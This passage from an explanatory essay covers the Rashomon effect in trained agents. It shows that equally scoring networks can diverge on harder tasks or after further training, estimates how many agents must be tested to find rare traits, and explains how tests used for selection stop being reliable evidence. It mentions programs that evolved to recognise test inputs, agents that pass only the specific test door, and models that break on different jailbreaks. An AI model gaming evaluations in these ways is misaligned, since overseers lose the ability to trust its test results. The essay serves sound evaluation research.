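Two policies can also behave identically throughout a task but process their inputs differently. Many different models can fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject. It defines two models as belonging to the same Rashomon set if their results differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every performance measure. They exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a threshold on some other measure. For example, an engineer might count two maze agents as equal if their rewards are within one point, and as different if their times at a locked door are more than five seconds apart.

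Gross, Betten and Spieker applied the idea to policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (December 2025). Their agent drives a taxi on a grid and must finish five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using the same data but different seeds.

To check that the networks behaved identically, the researchers used a program called a model checker. It starts from the first state, computes the policy's action, and follows every possible outcome until it has mapped all the states the policy can reach. Its result therefore doesn't depend on chance, as the results of test runs can. The largest group with identical behaviour contained 82 networks, all certain to finish five jobs.

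Gross and colleagues then calculated how strongly each input affected each network's output and ranked the inputs by importance. The rankings often differed within the group. For example, the second most important input was fuel for some networks and the taxi's horizontal position for others. They then required five networks from the group to complete more jobs. The table shows the probability of finishing them all.

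| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A majority vote at each step did much better than a randomly chosen network at six and seven jobs, but it failed at eight, where network 2 sometimes succeeded. Gross and colleagues also considered a "permissive" policy that may take any action chosen by at least one of the five networks. The model checker found a way to finish up to ten jobs with certainty using only those actions. This is a best case because it requires picking the right action at every step, which the five networks don't do themselves.

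The experiment shows that networks that behave identically on one task can behave very differently on a slightly longer one. It doesn't show that the rankings could have predicted which network would fail, and Gross and colleagues leave that question to future work. The practical value of comparing internals depends on whether it can predict such failures. Ganesh and colleagues report many studies that found conflicting explanations for the predictions of equally good models, so an unusual ranking alone is weak evidence of unusual behaviour.

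Similar large-scale structure does not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how parts of four language models, trained from different seeds, responded to different kinds of text, and found that the models' large-scale structure was strikingly similar. But a difference like the one between A and B may involve few weights, and a comparison of large-scale structure could easily miss it.

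### Further training and perturbation

Agents with equal scores may also learn the same new task differently. To test this, an engineer trains copies of each agent on the task and compares how fast they learn and how they behave at the end.

Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on two goals in succession. Preferences from the first stage often remained after the second, even for colours or shapes that the second goal lacked. When the goals shared a feature, agents valued the new feature less than they would have otherwise. They explain this with a model in which an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's colour and shape. In this model, training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target.

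A simplified version shows how further training can separate agents with equal scores. Suppose the target value is 4 and both features of a goal are equally easy to learn. An agent reaches a lone object of value *v* with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Two agents have learned to reach red crosses. The first gives red a value of 4 and the cross shape 0, while the second gives red 0 and the cross shape 4. Both then train on black crosses. The first agent raises black and the cross shape to 2 each. The second already values a black cross at 4, so it learns nothing. The table shows how often each would reach an object.

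| Object | First agent, before | Second agent, before | First agent, after | Second agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 98% | 98% | Over 99% | 98% |
| Black cross | 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Black ring | 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% |

The two agents score the same on each goal once they have trained on it, but their learning curves on black crosses show the difference between them. Testing them on a black ring also shows the difference, but only after the extra training.

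Language models can diverge in this way too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a study of models that differed only in the last part of their initial training data. The models refused requests similarly after one stage of fine-tuning, but differently after the same further training.

Further training is random, so two copies of the same agent may also end up different. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, measures this variation by repeating the fine-tuning three times, changing only the random seed. Three repeats can give a rough idea of the variation but are too few to compare two agents reliably. Even if the agents are alike, there is a 10% chance that all three copies of one will score higher than all three copies of the other. With five copies each, the chance is under 1%.

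Another version, which takes less compute, adds small random changes to copies of an agent's weights and counts how many copies still work. This could detect differences in mutational robustness, but it needs many copies. If random changes ruin 20% of one agent's copies and 30% of another's, an engineer needs about 290 copies of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both versions can miss a difference in how the agents behave at locked doors if the agents never encounter one.

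### How many agents to test

Even a perfect test finds a trait only if the engineer applies it to an agent that has the trait. If k of N agents carry a trait and the engineer tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one carrier is

1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n)

If two of 20 agents carry the trait and the engineer tests five at random, the chance of missing both carriers is (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 55%, so the engineer finds at least one about 45% of the time. Testing only the top scorer finds one 10% of the time if the trait is unrelated to the score.

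| Agents tested out of 20 | One carrier | Two carriers | Five carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 14 | 70% | 92% | Over 99% |

If only the top scorer will be deployed, testing it is most urgent. Testing the others shows whether the search also produced alternatives and what another run might produce.

Carriers don't always show the trait when tested. Suppose a carrier shows it in only 30% of trials, and the engineer can run 40 trials. Giving eight trials to each of five random agents finds at least one of the two carriers about 42% of the time. Giving two trials to each of the 20 agents finds at least one 76% of the time, because it tests both carriers.

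Ancestry records can make sampling more efficient. If the 20 agents form ten pairs of recent copies, and one pair carries the trait, testing one agent from each pair will find it. Testing ten agents at random would miss it 24% of the time.

Some traits are so rare that they probably won't appear in a population of 20. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is one in 512, training 100 agents would produce such an agent about 18% of the time, and a 95% chance would require training about 1,530. The rate is very uncertain, though, because a single case is compatible with anything from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this agent by searching the results for anything unusual, and agents with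 some oddity are more common than agents with any particular one.

If 20 agents from independent runs all pass a test, up to 14% of runs could still produce a carrier, at 95% confidence. Twenty agents from one PBT run provide weaker evidence, because they may all have inherited their response from the same recent ancestor.

### When a test becomes part of selection

An engineer who finds the difference between A and B may want to add a locked door to one of the ten test mazes. If B loses 20 points in that maze by pushing at the door, its average falls by two points. When the standard deviation of agents' scores is ten points, this gap is 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a selection coefficient of about 0.11. Among 20 agents under truncation, s × Nₑ is about 3.9, so B is no longer neutral and selection usually removes it. If only one maze in 100 had the locked door and the spread of scores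 stayed the same, the gap would be 0.02 standard deviations, which is below the nearly neutral threshold for 20 agents.

Adding locked doors to the training mazes can have a stronger effect, because every agent then learns from them directly. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it much more often in the altered game.

Once the locked-door maze affects selection, passing it is weaker evidence that an agent turns back at locked doors in general. Suppose the test door is always red. Half of the agents turn back at any locked door, 45% push at every locked door, and 5% turn back only at red ones. Before selection, about 55% of agents pass the test, and 91% of those would also turn back at other locked doors. After selection removes the agents that always push, every agent passes, and the two remaining kinds are neutral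 variants under this test. Without new variation, drift gives the agents that turn back only at red doors a 9% chance of taking over the population. The pass rate stays at 100% whichever kind takes over.

If turning back at every locked door also makes an agent slightly too cautious in ordinary mazes, selection would favour agents that turn back only at red doors. Ofria's self-copying programs showed a more extreme version of this when they evolved to recognise the test inputs. Changing the test during the run, as in Eicher's simulations, makes a fixed trick less useful, but each new test that affects which agents are copied also becomes part of selection.

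Choosing the best agent on a test also selects for luck and for features peculiar to that test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how reliably one could prove that small changes to an image would not alter a classifier's answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.97 across seeds. On images of frost on Mars the correlation was weak, so the best seed on one test set was not reliably good on the other. The best of 20 agents on a normally distributed measure is typically 1.87 standard deviations above average. On a second test, we would expect that agent to be 1.8 standard deviations above average if the correlation between tests were 0.97, but only 0.56 if it were 0.3. Ganesh and colleagues also warn that choosing among many trained models risks overfitting to the selection test.

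An independent check therefore needs situations that have not affected training, copying or the choice of the final agent. The engineer could use red doors for selection and keep doors of other colours and shapes for one final test. But that test also becomes part of selection if the engineer discards every run that fails it and starts again. Suppose that agents with trait A always pass and agents with trait B pass 10% of the time. If half of all runs produce an agent with trait A, a passing agent has a 91% chance of having that trait. If only 5% of runs do, the chance is 34%. The engineer eventually gets a passing agent in both cases, after about two runs on average in the first and about seven in the second, so the number of failed runs is worth recording with the test result.
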